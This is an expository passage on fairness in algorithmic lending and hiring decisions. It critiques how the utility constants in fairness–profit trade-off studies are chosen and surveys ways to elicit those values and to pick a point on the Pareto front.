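In the hiring example, the employer breaks even at a success probability of 1/21 and the candidates at 1/3. If a bad match lowered a candidate's utility by 0.4 instead of 4, the candidates would break even at 0.4/8.4, which is also 1/21. The employer and the candidates would then agree about every appointment, so there would be no trade-off between the employer's utility and the candidates' average utility. A gap between groups could still cause a conflict with a regulator, but that conflict would also change.

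Choosing constants that produce a conflict is reasonable in a demonstration, since a front with a single point would show very little. It is a problem when general conclusions rest on the same experiments. Gupta and colleagues report that lotteries improve fairness on all their datasets without much loss to the decision maker, but they tested each dataset with constants chosen partly to make such an improvement possible.

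Cooper and Abrams (2021) make a broader version of this objection in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They argue that researchers choose to set fairness against accuracy, then treat the trade-off as a fact about the world. The literature often refers to the "cost of fairness" but rarely to the cost of accuracy, so fairness is the goal that has to be justified. Hertweck and colleagues cite this paper and accept that the two goals don't always conflict. They reply that a decision maker who mainly wants fairness would still need to answer the questions about utility, groups and justice, and could skip only the last question, about the trade-off.

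Using two utilities avoids part of the criticism, because accuracy is no longer the goal when the front is drawn. The matrices can also show that a lender and its applicants want the same thing, but only if the person who fills them in hasn't ruled this out beforehand.

### One number for people in different positions

Cooper and Abrams also examine a paper by Bakker and colleagues, who wanted to collect more data about disadvantaged applicants and attached a cost to each piece of information. Cooper and Abrams object that the costs have no clear source and are the same for everybody. Disclosing one's gender identity, for example, is a greater burden for a transgender person than for others.

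The −1 for refusing a good applicant has the same weakness. It assumes that another bank will approve the loan. Suppose this is true for half of these applicants, while a refusal costs the other half 9 points because they have nowhere else to go. The average harm is 5, which gives a break-even probability of 0.25. Now consider two applicants:

| Applicant | p | Harm of a mistaken refusal | Gain from a loan | Decision at a cut-off of 0.25 |
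|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has other lenders | 0.28 | 1 | −0.5 | grant |
| Has no other lender | 0.22 | 9 | +0.3 | refuse |

Each decision is wrong for the applicant concerned, although the constant is right on average. Separate matrices for women and men would not solve this, because both applicants could be women.

The −1 also depends on what other lenders do. If every bank used the same model and the same cut-off, an applicant refused by one would be refused by all. The harm would then be much greater than 1, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. Selbst and colleagues call this kind of problem the ripple effect trap, in which a new technology changes the social system around it and so undermines its designers' assumptions.

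Hertweck and colleagues rely on experts to judge what is good for applicants, and concede that these judgments may not match what the applicants themselves want or believe. This matters most when an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying asks for a loan and a lender following the matrix refuses it for the applicant's own good. The matrix treats applicants who are too optimistic about repaying, for whom refusal is a kindness, the same as those who understand the risk and need the money urgently enough to accept it.

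### What happens after the decision

Each entry has to cover all the consequences of a decision. A default can keep a borrower from getting a mortgage years later, and a refusal can leave someone without the repayment record the next bank wants to see. Suppose a refusal lowers a good applicant's chance of a loan next year by 30 percentage points, and that loan would be worth 11 utility points. The harm of the refusal then rises from 1 to 4.3, and the applicant's break-even probability falls from 0.31 to 0.26.

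Cooper and Abrams criticise Corbett-Davies and colleagues' study of pretrial detention for counting only immediate costs and benefits. The study leaves out the possibility that detaining someone may make a later arrest more likely. Cooper and Abrams find this omission odd in research addressed to policymakers, who usually care about long-term effects.

The success probabilities can also be wrong, because they are estimated from past records. American lenders long denied loans to qualified Black applicants, so these records may mark people who would have repaid as likely defaulters. A model trained on such records underestimates these applicants' success probabilities. Carefully chosen constants can't correct this, because the calculation multiplies them by the wrong probabilities. In the 2022 example, an applicant with a true p of 0.40 gains 1.4 points from a loan on average. If the model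 puts p at 0.25, the same matrix gives an average loss of 1 point, so refusing the loan wrongly appears to be better for the applicant.

### Numbers that look measured

The paper reports the synthetic credit lender's gain as 28.5473. The four decimal places come from averaging simulated data, and the figure depends on an unstated interest rate. A reader could easily mistake it for a measurement. Cooper and Abrams argue that expressing fairness in mathematical terms gives it the authority of science and suggests that there is a best answer to calculate.

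Selbst and colleagues warn that people may come to favour whatever a tool measures. Risk scores in criminal sentencing, for example, estimate how dangerous a person is, which matters if the purpose of prison is to keep dangerous people off the streets. But punishment has at least six other traditional purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a court that relies on the score may neglect them. The same could happen to any harm overlooked when setting a utility matrix, such as the stress of being in debt.

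Who chooses the numbers also matters. Selbst and colleagues point out that researchers who define fairness are deciding whose problems count, and may become "accidental kingmakers" for groups that already have access to researchers. People subject to the technology often have little say. Selbst and colleagues also hold that fairness is politically contested and its meaning changes over time, so fixing it in code without an open process takes sides in a political dispute. Neither Hertweck and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report asking any borrowers what a default would mean to them.

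### How well the authors' replies hold up

Gupta and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say the constants are not meant as moral prescriptions, and call the hiring values illustrative. This is a good defence of the method, which works with any numbers, but it doesn't cover the experimental findings. For example, the amount of utility the lender keeps under each idea of justice would change with the constants.

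They also claim, more ambitiously, that the theory doesn't depend on specific values. It requires only that utilities be averages over the four outcomes and that the fairness score have a known curvature. They argue that what matters is therefore the structure of the utilities, such as whether the decision maker's gain and loss are of similar size and whether the parties' interests are aligned.

Wilms and Heitz's theorem partly supports this claim because it holds for any subject matrix. But which kind of threshold can be optimal depends on the constants. In the sepsis example, the patient's break-even probability is exactly 1, so only lower bounds can be optimal. If survival with a ventilator were worth 101 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be 0.95 and upper bounds could also be optimal, though only for a regulator who cared enormously about lowering one group's average.

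The structure that Gupta and colleagues refer to also comes from the constants. In all five of their datasets, the decision maker gains more from a good decision than it loses on a bad one. The ratio of gain to loss is 6 for sepsis, 10 for German credit, 20 for hiring, 64 for synthetic credit and 800 for Home Credit. For the 2022 bank, it is one tenth. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from lotteries when the gain was no larger than the loss, so their results imply that lotteries should not help the bank whose constants they cite. This condition is not exact, as the example of an employer with equal stakes showed, but for this bank it agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a higher cut-off was more profitable than a lottery.

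Their measure of alignment, the sum of the products of matching entries, doesn't detect the reversal either. Per unit lent, it is 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 6 for the 2022 bank and its applicants, and it is about 288 for the synthetic credit lender and its applicants. Both are positive, so both pairs count as aligned, although the 2022 bank refuses many people who would gain from a loan and the synthetic credit lender lends to many who would lose.

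Cooper and Abrams suggest that fairness researchers test their moral assumptions as mathematicians often test theirs, by relaxing an assumption to see whether the result still holds. They quote the economist Edward Leamer, who wrote that "an inference is not believable if it is fragile". The finding that group-specific rules do at least as well as shared ones passes this test, because a decision maker can always give both groups the same rule. The benefit of lotteries is fragile, since it can disappear if a default costs the lender the whole loan instead of 1% of it.

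Gupta and colleagues ran one test of this kind, the German credit experiment in which a repaid loan was worth more to women. Lotteries improved the normalised hypervolume of shared rules by only 0.05, compared with 0.17 when both groups had the same matrix. The two figures use different reference points, so they are only roughly comparable. More importantly, the test changed a benefit to the applicant but left the lender's loss on a default at only 1% of the loan. Gupta and colleagues list contested utilities as a limitation and call for sensitivity analysis.

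The strongest reply comes from Hertweck and colleagues, who argue that people who use a standard fairness metric make the same choices without stating them. A regulator who compares selection rates, for instance, treats a loan as equally valuable to someone who repays and someone who defaults, which is harder to defend than a value of −5 for the person who defaults.

This is right, and printing the constants is also useful, since none of the calculations in this section would be possible without them. But the reply shows only that standard metrics are no better, not that the chosen values are good. A value copied from an earlier example can be as unexamined as one that nobody wrote down. Hertweck and her co-authors acknowledge that they only sketch how stakeholders could make these choices, and that a practical method for eliciting them still has to be developed.

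## Other ways to settle the constants and the point on the front

Using two utility matrices to compare decision rules requires choosing the numbers in the matrices and then a point on the front. Researchers can ask people for these values, measure how decisions affect applicants, infer values from past choices, or replace exact numbers with ranges. Most of these methods solve only part of the problem, and some still require somebody to set a number by hand.

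### An experiment with job coaching

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tested whether people choose a different fairness metric when they first have to think about utility. Hertweck also co-authored the framework being tested. The preregistered experiment took place at the University of Zurich in March 2024, with 109 participants who had a background in science or engineering and an average age of 23.

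In the scenario, an employment agency offers job coaching to people a model predicts will find a job afterwards. Coaching costs $10,000 a person, a salary is worth twice the unemployment benefit, and nobody finds a job without coaching. The model's decisions favoured white over Black job seekers. Participants had to pick the most suitable of four metrics for comparing the two groups. The 54 people in the unguided condition picked one directly. The 55 in the guided condition chose a utility matrix, then decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job. These two answers determined the metric.

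| Metric | White | Black | Unguided choices | Guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 72% | 19 | 6 |
| Selection rate | 88% | 67% | 14 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 87% | 17 | 31 |
| Share of all job seekers who get coaching and find a job | 69% | 46% | 4 | 10 |

The true positive rates are recalculated from the other figures, because the 78% and 69% given in the paper are positive predictive values, the shares of coached people who find a job. The gap between the groups is about the same either way.

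Guidance clearly changed the choices, but the options offered may explain much of the change. Three matrices and two answers make six combinations, of which three lead to the true positive rate and one to each of the other metrics. Random picking would therefore produce about 27 choices of the true positive rate, and the guided choices don't differ significantly from random picking (p = 0.64). The paper emphasises the increase from 4 to 10 in the last row, for the metric it considers the best reflection of average utility. It reports a z-score of 3.28 for this increase, but the counts give about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

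Perceived fairness did not differ between the conditions. Participants rated the agency's decisions again after calculating their chosen metric for both groups, and the larger the gap they found, the less fair they rated the decisions. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.2 among those who had chosen accuracy and 2.5 among those who had chosen the metric in the last row. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the gap matters more than the metric, but the data can hardly separate the two effects because each metric came with one fixed gap. Still, the result suggests that an agency could make the same decisions look fairer by choosing a metric with a small gap, and Kandul and colleagues warn that guidance can be used to manipulate people.

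The experiment doesn't show what deliberation would achieve, because each participant answered alone, as an outsider, about a fictional agency in another country. It also didn't elicit any utility constants, because the three matrices were ready-made and contained only zeros and ones. Someone who thought coaching without a job was worth 0.3 had to round it to 0, and nobody could record a harm. For the 31 people who compared only those who would find a job, the choice of matrix made no difference, because all three matrices then lead to the true positive rate.

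### Groups, surveys and stakeholders' reward tables

In the study reported in *EARN Fairness* (2024), eighteen people without prior knowledge of AI chose fairness metrics for a credit-rating system, first individually and then by negotiating in three teams of six. No metric was a general favourite, and people gave good reasons for different ones. The teams usually compromised by combining several metrics. This settles the disagreement among team members, but it leaves a lender with several fairness scores that may conflict, and so with another trade-off to resolve.

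Workshops also reach few people. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) reports using crowdsourcing for this reason, for example by having people choose between models after seeing how they perform. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) makes the questions easier. It shows a person two individuals and asks whether they must get the same outcome, whether one must do at least as well as the other, or whether there should be no constraint. The answers restrict the decision rule directly, but they can't fill in a utility matrix because they don't measure how good or bad any outcome is.

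Survey answers may be unreliable when the questions are hypothetical and the answers have no consequences. Hufe and Weishaar's *Just Cheap Talk?* compared a hypothetical survey on fair incomes with an experiment in which respondents' choices could set a real person's monthly earnings at between $500 and $5,700. The results were nearly identical, and the preferences were stable over time. But these respondents were impartial spectators, with no stake in the outcome. Pfeuffer and co-authors found in an online experiment with 929 participants that a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness better than the system's transparency or the type of task. A bank that asks only its current borrowers about fairness may therefore get more positive answers than one that also asks the people it refused.

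Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose a way to use stakeholders' answers once somebody has collected them. Each stakeholder rates every combination of decision and outcome from 0 to 1. A model learns from a sample of these ratings to predict the rest. The ratings may differ from one applicant to another, so a refusal could count as worse for somebody with no other lender. The system then predicts each applicant's outcome, calculates every stakeholder's expected rating of each possible decision, and applies a compromise rule. In a test on data from the American lender Lending Club, the stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The bank could grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the loan could be repaid fully, partly or not at all.

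The researchers invented the ratings in this test by writing typical preferences for each party and adding random noise, rather than collecting ratings from banks, applicants or regulators. The test therefore shows how the method behaves, not what borrowers want. Compromise rules came closer to equal selection rates than purely predictive rules did, but were usually less accurate. The conflict between performance and fairness grew when the researchers made the parties more self-interested, so the results depended on the invented ratings. A better prediction model raised accuracy and profit under rules with a single objective but did not clearly change how the compromises compared.

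The method also leaves stakeholders out of some choices. Whoever runs the system sets weights for accuracy, fairness, profit and other measures, and these weights determine which compromise rule is selected. Rating every outcome from 0 to 1 makes the best outcome for the bank count the same as the best outcome for the applicant, which matters for a maximin compromise because it compares the parties' ratings directly. Vineis and colleagues also assume that stakeholders answer honestly, but an applicants' association that knew how the system worked would have a reason to exaggerate the harm of a refusal.

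### Measuring what a loan does to people

A lender could instead find out how applicants fare by approving some at random, or by comparing people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Comparing all borrowers with all refused applicants wouldn't be enough, because the two groups differed before the decision.

In a South African field experiment published by the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman in 2010, a lender randomly approved some applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The loans cost about 200% a year, yet people selected for approval were on average better off afterwards on a range of measures. There was also some evidence that the loans were profitable. If so, the lender's original cut-off was too strict for both parties, and its rule was not on the Pareto front.

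An experiment near one cut-off estimates the applicants' expected gain at one success probability. It doesn't fill in any single cell of the matrix, because nobody knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid. But the expected gain from a loan is a straight line in p, so experiments at two different probabilities are enough to draw it. Suppose random approval raises a measure of well-being by 1.4 points at p = 0.40 and by 7.8 points at p = 0.80. The slope is 6.4/0.4 = 16, and the line meets p = 0 at 1.4 − 0.4 × 16 = −5. The lender has now estimated two differences between cells:

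v10 − v00 = −5, the effect of a loan on someone who would default

v11 − v01 = 16 − 5 = 11, the effect of a loan on someone who would repay.

The applicants' break-even probability is 5/16, as in the lending example. The lender has learned the harm of a default without deliberately causing anyone to default. But the estimate is sensitive to error. A measurement of 2.4 points instead of 1.4 at p = 0.40 would have lowered the break-even probability from 0.31 to 0.22.

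The method also assumes that a repaid loan is worth the same to borrowers with different values of p, and that the lender's probabilities are calibrated. It can't determine v01 − v00, the difference between refusing someone who would repay and refusing someone who wouldn't, since refused applicants with a high p may do better than those with a low p only because they have higher incomes. Calculating a fairness score that averages over whole groups requires this difference, so an experiment alone isn't enough.

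Somebody also has to decide what to measure. A loan may both raise a borrower's income and cause stress, and combining the two effects into one utility requires a weight for each. A follow-up after a year misses the later consequences of a default. Measurement can therefore replace a guess about the size of an effect, but somebody still has to judge how much the effect matters.

### Inferring values from decisions

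Past decisions may also reveal what a decision maker values. In *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Blandin and Kash (2024) assume that an expert, such as a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness, maximises a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness metrics. To find the weights, their method starts with a random classifier and looks for weights under which the expert's results score better than the classifier's. It then trains a new classifier to score as well as possible under those weights, and repeats both steps until the expert's results and the classifier's are barely distinguishable. The new classifiers must decide without knowing Y, as the expert did, because otherwise the method would treat the expert's honest mistakes as deliberate.

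The "experts" in the tests were four existing fairness algorithms whose goals were known. For an algorithm designed to equalise selection rates, the method correctly put a high weight on that goal. It also worked when the population changed. Classifiers built for Mississippi using weights learned from decisions about people in Massachusetts mostly behaved more like the expert algorithm than classifiers trained to copy its decisions did. The method worked less well for metrics such as the positive predictive value, which it can't represent directly.

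No human decision maker took part, so the study doesn't show that a real admissions board has stable weights to recover. If the expert is biased, the method may learn the bias. Blandin and Kash also acknowledge that different sets of weights can explain the same decisions, and this problem is serious for utility matrices. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to anyone with a repayment probability above 0.88. All of these explanations fit:

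| Bank's loss on a default | Harm of a default to the applicant | Value the bank places on one point for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5 points | $35 |
| $10,000 | 20 points | $44 |
| $10,000 | 50 points | $87 |
| $7,333 | any | $0 |

In the last row, the bank recovers part of the money and cares only about profit. An observer could test this explanation with the bank's accounts, but not with its decisions alone. Even with the accounts, the observer must fix the applicants' matrix before inferring what the bank thinks a point is worth, and the applicants' values are the hardest to obtain. In *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) also try to infer from behaviour how much agents value each other's welfare, using Bayesian methods. Such methods can give a range of plausible values, but they would still need outside information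 to separate the explanations in the table.

Inferring one weight is easier when people make choices for that purpose. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. Giving rides where they prevent the most missed appearances per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse. With a budget of $80,000, this policy would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty for unequal spending, weighted by λ, from the policy's value. It suggests asking policymakers to choose between pairs of results, then using the λ that best fits their choices.

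The same procedure works for the bank. If its board prefers a profit of $40.80 per applicant and an applicants' average of 0.705 to a profit of $45.50 and an average of 0.434, it values a point at more than $17. If it also prefers the first result to a profit of $35.00 and an average of 0.835, it values a point at less than $45. More questions would narrow this range further.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also polled 136 Americans about a fictional county where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents. Most were willing to give up some court appearances so that Black clients would get more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions within each party varied widely. Averaging such answers would give a policymaker a definite λ, but one that many respondents reject. The procedure also settles only the weight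 on equality, so the researchers still set by hand how much a court appearance is worth compared with a ride, and how much more both matter to people who often encounter the police.

### Using ranges instead of exact numbers

An analyst doesn't always need exact constants and can instead vary them over a plausible range, keeping the rules that stay on the front throughout. The welfare front consists of the cut-offs between the two parties' break-even probabilities. In the earlier worked example, these probabilities were 0.3125 for the applicants and 0.909 for the bank, and the bank loses money overall with a cut-off below 0.818.

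Suppose we know only that a default lowers an applicant's utility by 5 to 20 points, a repaid loan raises it by 5 to 10, and a wrongful refusal lowers it by 1 to 10. The applicant's break-even probability then lies between 0.20 and 0.77. Every cut-off from 0.77 to 0.909 is therefore on the front whatever the true values are. These include every cut-off on the front that the bank can afford, so disagreement within these ranges about the harm of a default doesn't change which rules the bank should consider.

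The method is less helpful when the uncertain number is one of the lender's. If a default might cost the lender either 1% of the loan or all of it, the lender's break-even probability might be 0.091 or 0.909, respectively. The only cut-off on the front in both cases is 0.3125, where the applicants' average utility is highest. Here the analyst should first look at the lender's accounts.

Doctors use a similar method called decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging prediction models. A doctor deciding on biopsies may not be able to say exactly how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. But the doctor can often give a range for the probability of cancer at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile. For each such threshold probability t, the analyst calculates

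net benefit = (TP / n) − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients, TP the number of patients with cancer who get a biopsy, and FP the number without cancer who get one. The fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary biopsy divided by the benefit of a necessary one. A model is useful if its net benefit is higher than that of giving biopsies to everyone or to no one across the whole plausible range.

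The formula also works for loan applicants if TP counts borrowers who repay, FP counts borrowers who default, and t is the applicants' break-even probability. In medicine the treatment cut-off usually changes with t, but here the bank's rules stay fixed and only the applicants' interests vary. The results for the 200 applicants in the earlier table of counts are as follows.

| Rule | t = 0.31 | t = 0.65 | t = 0.80 |
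|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 50% threshold | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Lend to everyone | 0.42 | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 50% threshold is better for applicants than the 80% threshold as long as their break-even point is below 0.71. Stakeholders only need to agree on whether that point is above or below 0.71, which is easier than agreeing on four constants.

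Net benefit describes one party and one population, and a fairness score can be more sensitive to the constants. In the earlier comparison of the same two thresholds, the 50% rule had the better maximin score only if a default was worth more than −16.5 to the applicant, so a range from −5 to −20 would not settle which rule scores better. The ranges also need to be justified, and a range that is too narrow gives false confidence. Even when the same rules stay on the front, the amount the decision maker gives up for another point for the applicants changes with the harm of a default.

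### The German Credit front

Once the constants are fixed, someone still has to choose a point on the front. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate this choice with the German Credit data. They trained a logistic regression to predict repayment and tried 101 cut-offs for women and 101 for men, using each as both a lower and an upper bound, which makes 40,804 combinations. The fairness score is the maximin score among people who would repay. They number the points on the resulting front from 0, the most profitable, to 34, the fairest.

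At point 0, women do worse than men. Moving along the front steadily improves the position of the worse-off sex, though the gap between women and men sometimes widens. At point 34, women's and men's average utilities both reach the maximum of 10. Most of the 35 points lose the bank money, and the paper excludes these because a bank that chose one would eventually go out of business. Among the profitable points, the paper suggests that stakeholders may find points 3 to 5 attractive, since they combine a profit with high utility for both sexes. Moving back to point 2 would gain the bank little and make the outcome much less fair.

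The authors imagined the discussion between the bank and the applicants' representatives, so the appeal of points 3 to 5 is their judgment. They say they have "no principled solution" to the choice. In their view, it expresses how strongly the people consulted care about fairness and dislike losing utility. Baumann repeated in 2025 that this step, unlike the earlier ones, "is not guided by any kind of theory". The authors built a web application that displays the fairness scores and the decision maker's utility during such a discussion. Seeing the front helps people rule out wasteful choices, but they may still disagree about profit and fairness.

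The number of loss-making points depends on how fine the grid of cut-offs is. A finer grid would put more points on the front, and could add more to some parts than to others. The losses also depend on the assumption that the bank recovers nothing after a default. If it recovered half of each defaulted loan, more of the front would be profitable and different points might look attractive.

### Rules for choosing a point

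Several general rules could replace judgment by eye. The table applies them to the welfare front from the earlier worked example, with loans of $10,000. The last column again shows the profit given up per applicant.

| Selection rule | Cut-off | Bank's profit per applicant | Applicants' average | Price of a further point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 0.881 | $41 | 0.70 | $34 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining | 0.865 | $35 | 0.84 | $54 |
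| Bend, profitable part of the front | 0.864 | $34 | 0.85 | $57 |
| Minimum profit of $30 | 0.856 | $30 | 0.92 | $67 |
| Minimum applicants' average of 1 | 0.847 | $24 | 1.00 | $81 |
| Bend, whole front | 0.611 | −$444 | 2.57 | $688 |

The simplest way is to set a minimum. The bank states the least profit it will accept, and the applicants get the best result that allows. Alternatively, a regulator sets the lowest acceptable average for applicants, and the bank maximises its profit subject to that. A board can discuss a profit of $30 per applicant more easily than a weight of $67 per point, although both select the same point on this front. Zero is a natural minimum for a bank that has to survive, but any other figure needs a justification. Two minimums can also be incompatible, as here, where no rule gives the bank at least $30 per applicant and the applicants an average of at least 1.

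A bend is a place on the front where further fairness suddenly requires giving up more of the decision maker's utility. Such a bend makes points 3 to 5 attractive in the German Credit example. If a front has a sharp corner, people with quite different values may agree on it, since moving away in either direction would hurt one party a lot and help the other little. The front in the worked example has no corner, but one common rule can still locate a bend by drawing a straight line between the ends of the front and picking the point farthest from it. Rescaling an axis doesn't change the result, but choosing different ends does. With the applicants' best rule as one end, the bend is at 0.611, where the bank loses $444 per applicant. With the bank's break-even rule as that end instead, the bend is at 0.864.

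Bends in the front can also be accidents of the data. The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 loans, so moving from one of 101 cut-offs to the next changes the decision for about ten people on average, and fewer within one sex. A bend produced by a few borrowers may disappear in another sample. Before relying on a bend, a bank should redraw the front from several random samples of its data.

Bargaining theory starts from what each party would get if they failed to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than under no agreement. Vineis and colleagues include both among their compromise rules. Changing the scale on which either party measures utility doesn't affect these solutions, so nobody has to set an exchange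 rate between the two parties' utilities.

The first two rows of the table assume that the bank makes no loans if the talks fail. In that case, the bank earns nothing and the applicants average −0.5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets 77% of its largest possible gain. The Nash solution hardly depends on the disputed harm of a default. If the harm is 50 points instead of 5, the cut-off moves only from 0.881 to 0.889.

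The solution depends much more on what happens without an agreement. If the applicants could get an average of 0.5 from other lenders, the Nash cut-off would fall to 0.855 and the bank's profit to $29. If the bank could keep its most profitable rule, any concession would make it worse off, so the cut-off would stay at 0.909. The bank would concede only if a regulator, a court or the loss of customers made that rule unavailable. Bargaining solutions therefore reflect the parties' existing power, which is a reason to distrust them as a standard of fairness between a bank and people who urgently need money.

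The result also depends on whether the parties bargain over each loan or over one rule for everyone. Vineis and colleagues apply the compromise rule to each applicant separately. If failing to agree means a refusal, a bank and an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying can't reach a deal, because the bank expects to lose $650. The bank would lend only when both sides gain, which in this example is its most profitable rule. If the parties bargain over one rule for everyone, the bank can use its profits on the safest borrowers to pay for loans to somewhat riskier ones. But somebody then has to negotiate for all the applicants, including those with a 95% chance of repaying, who get a loan under every rule in the table and gain nothing from a lower cut-off.
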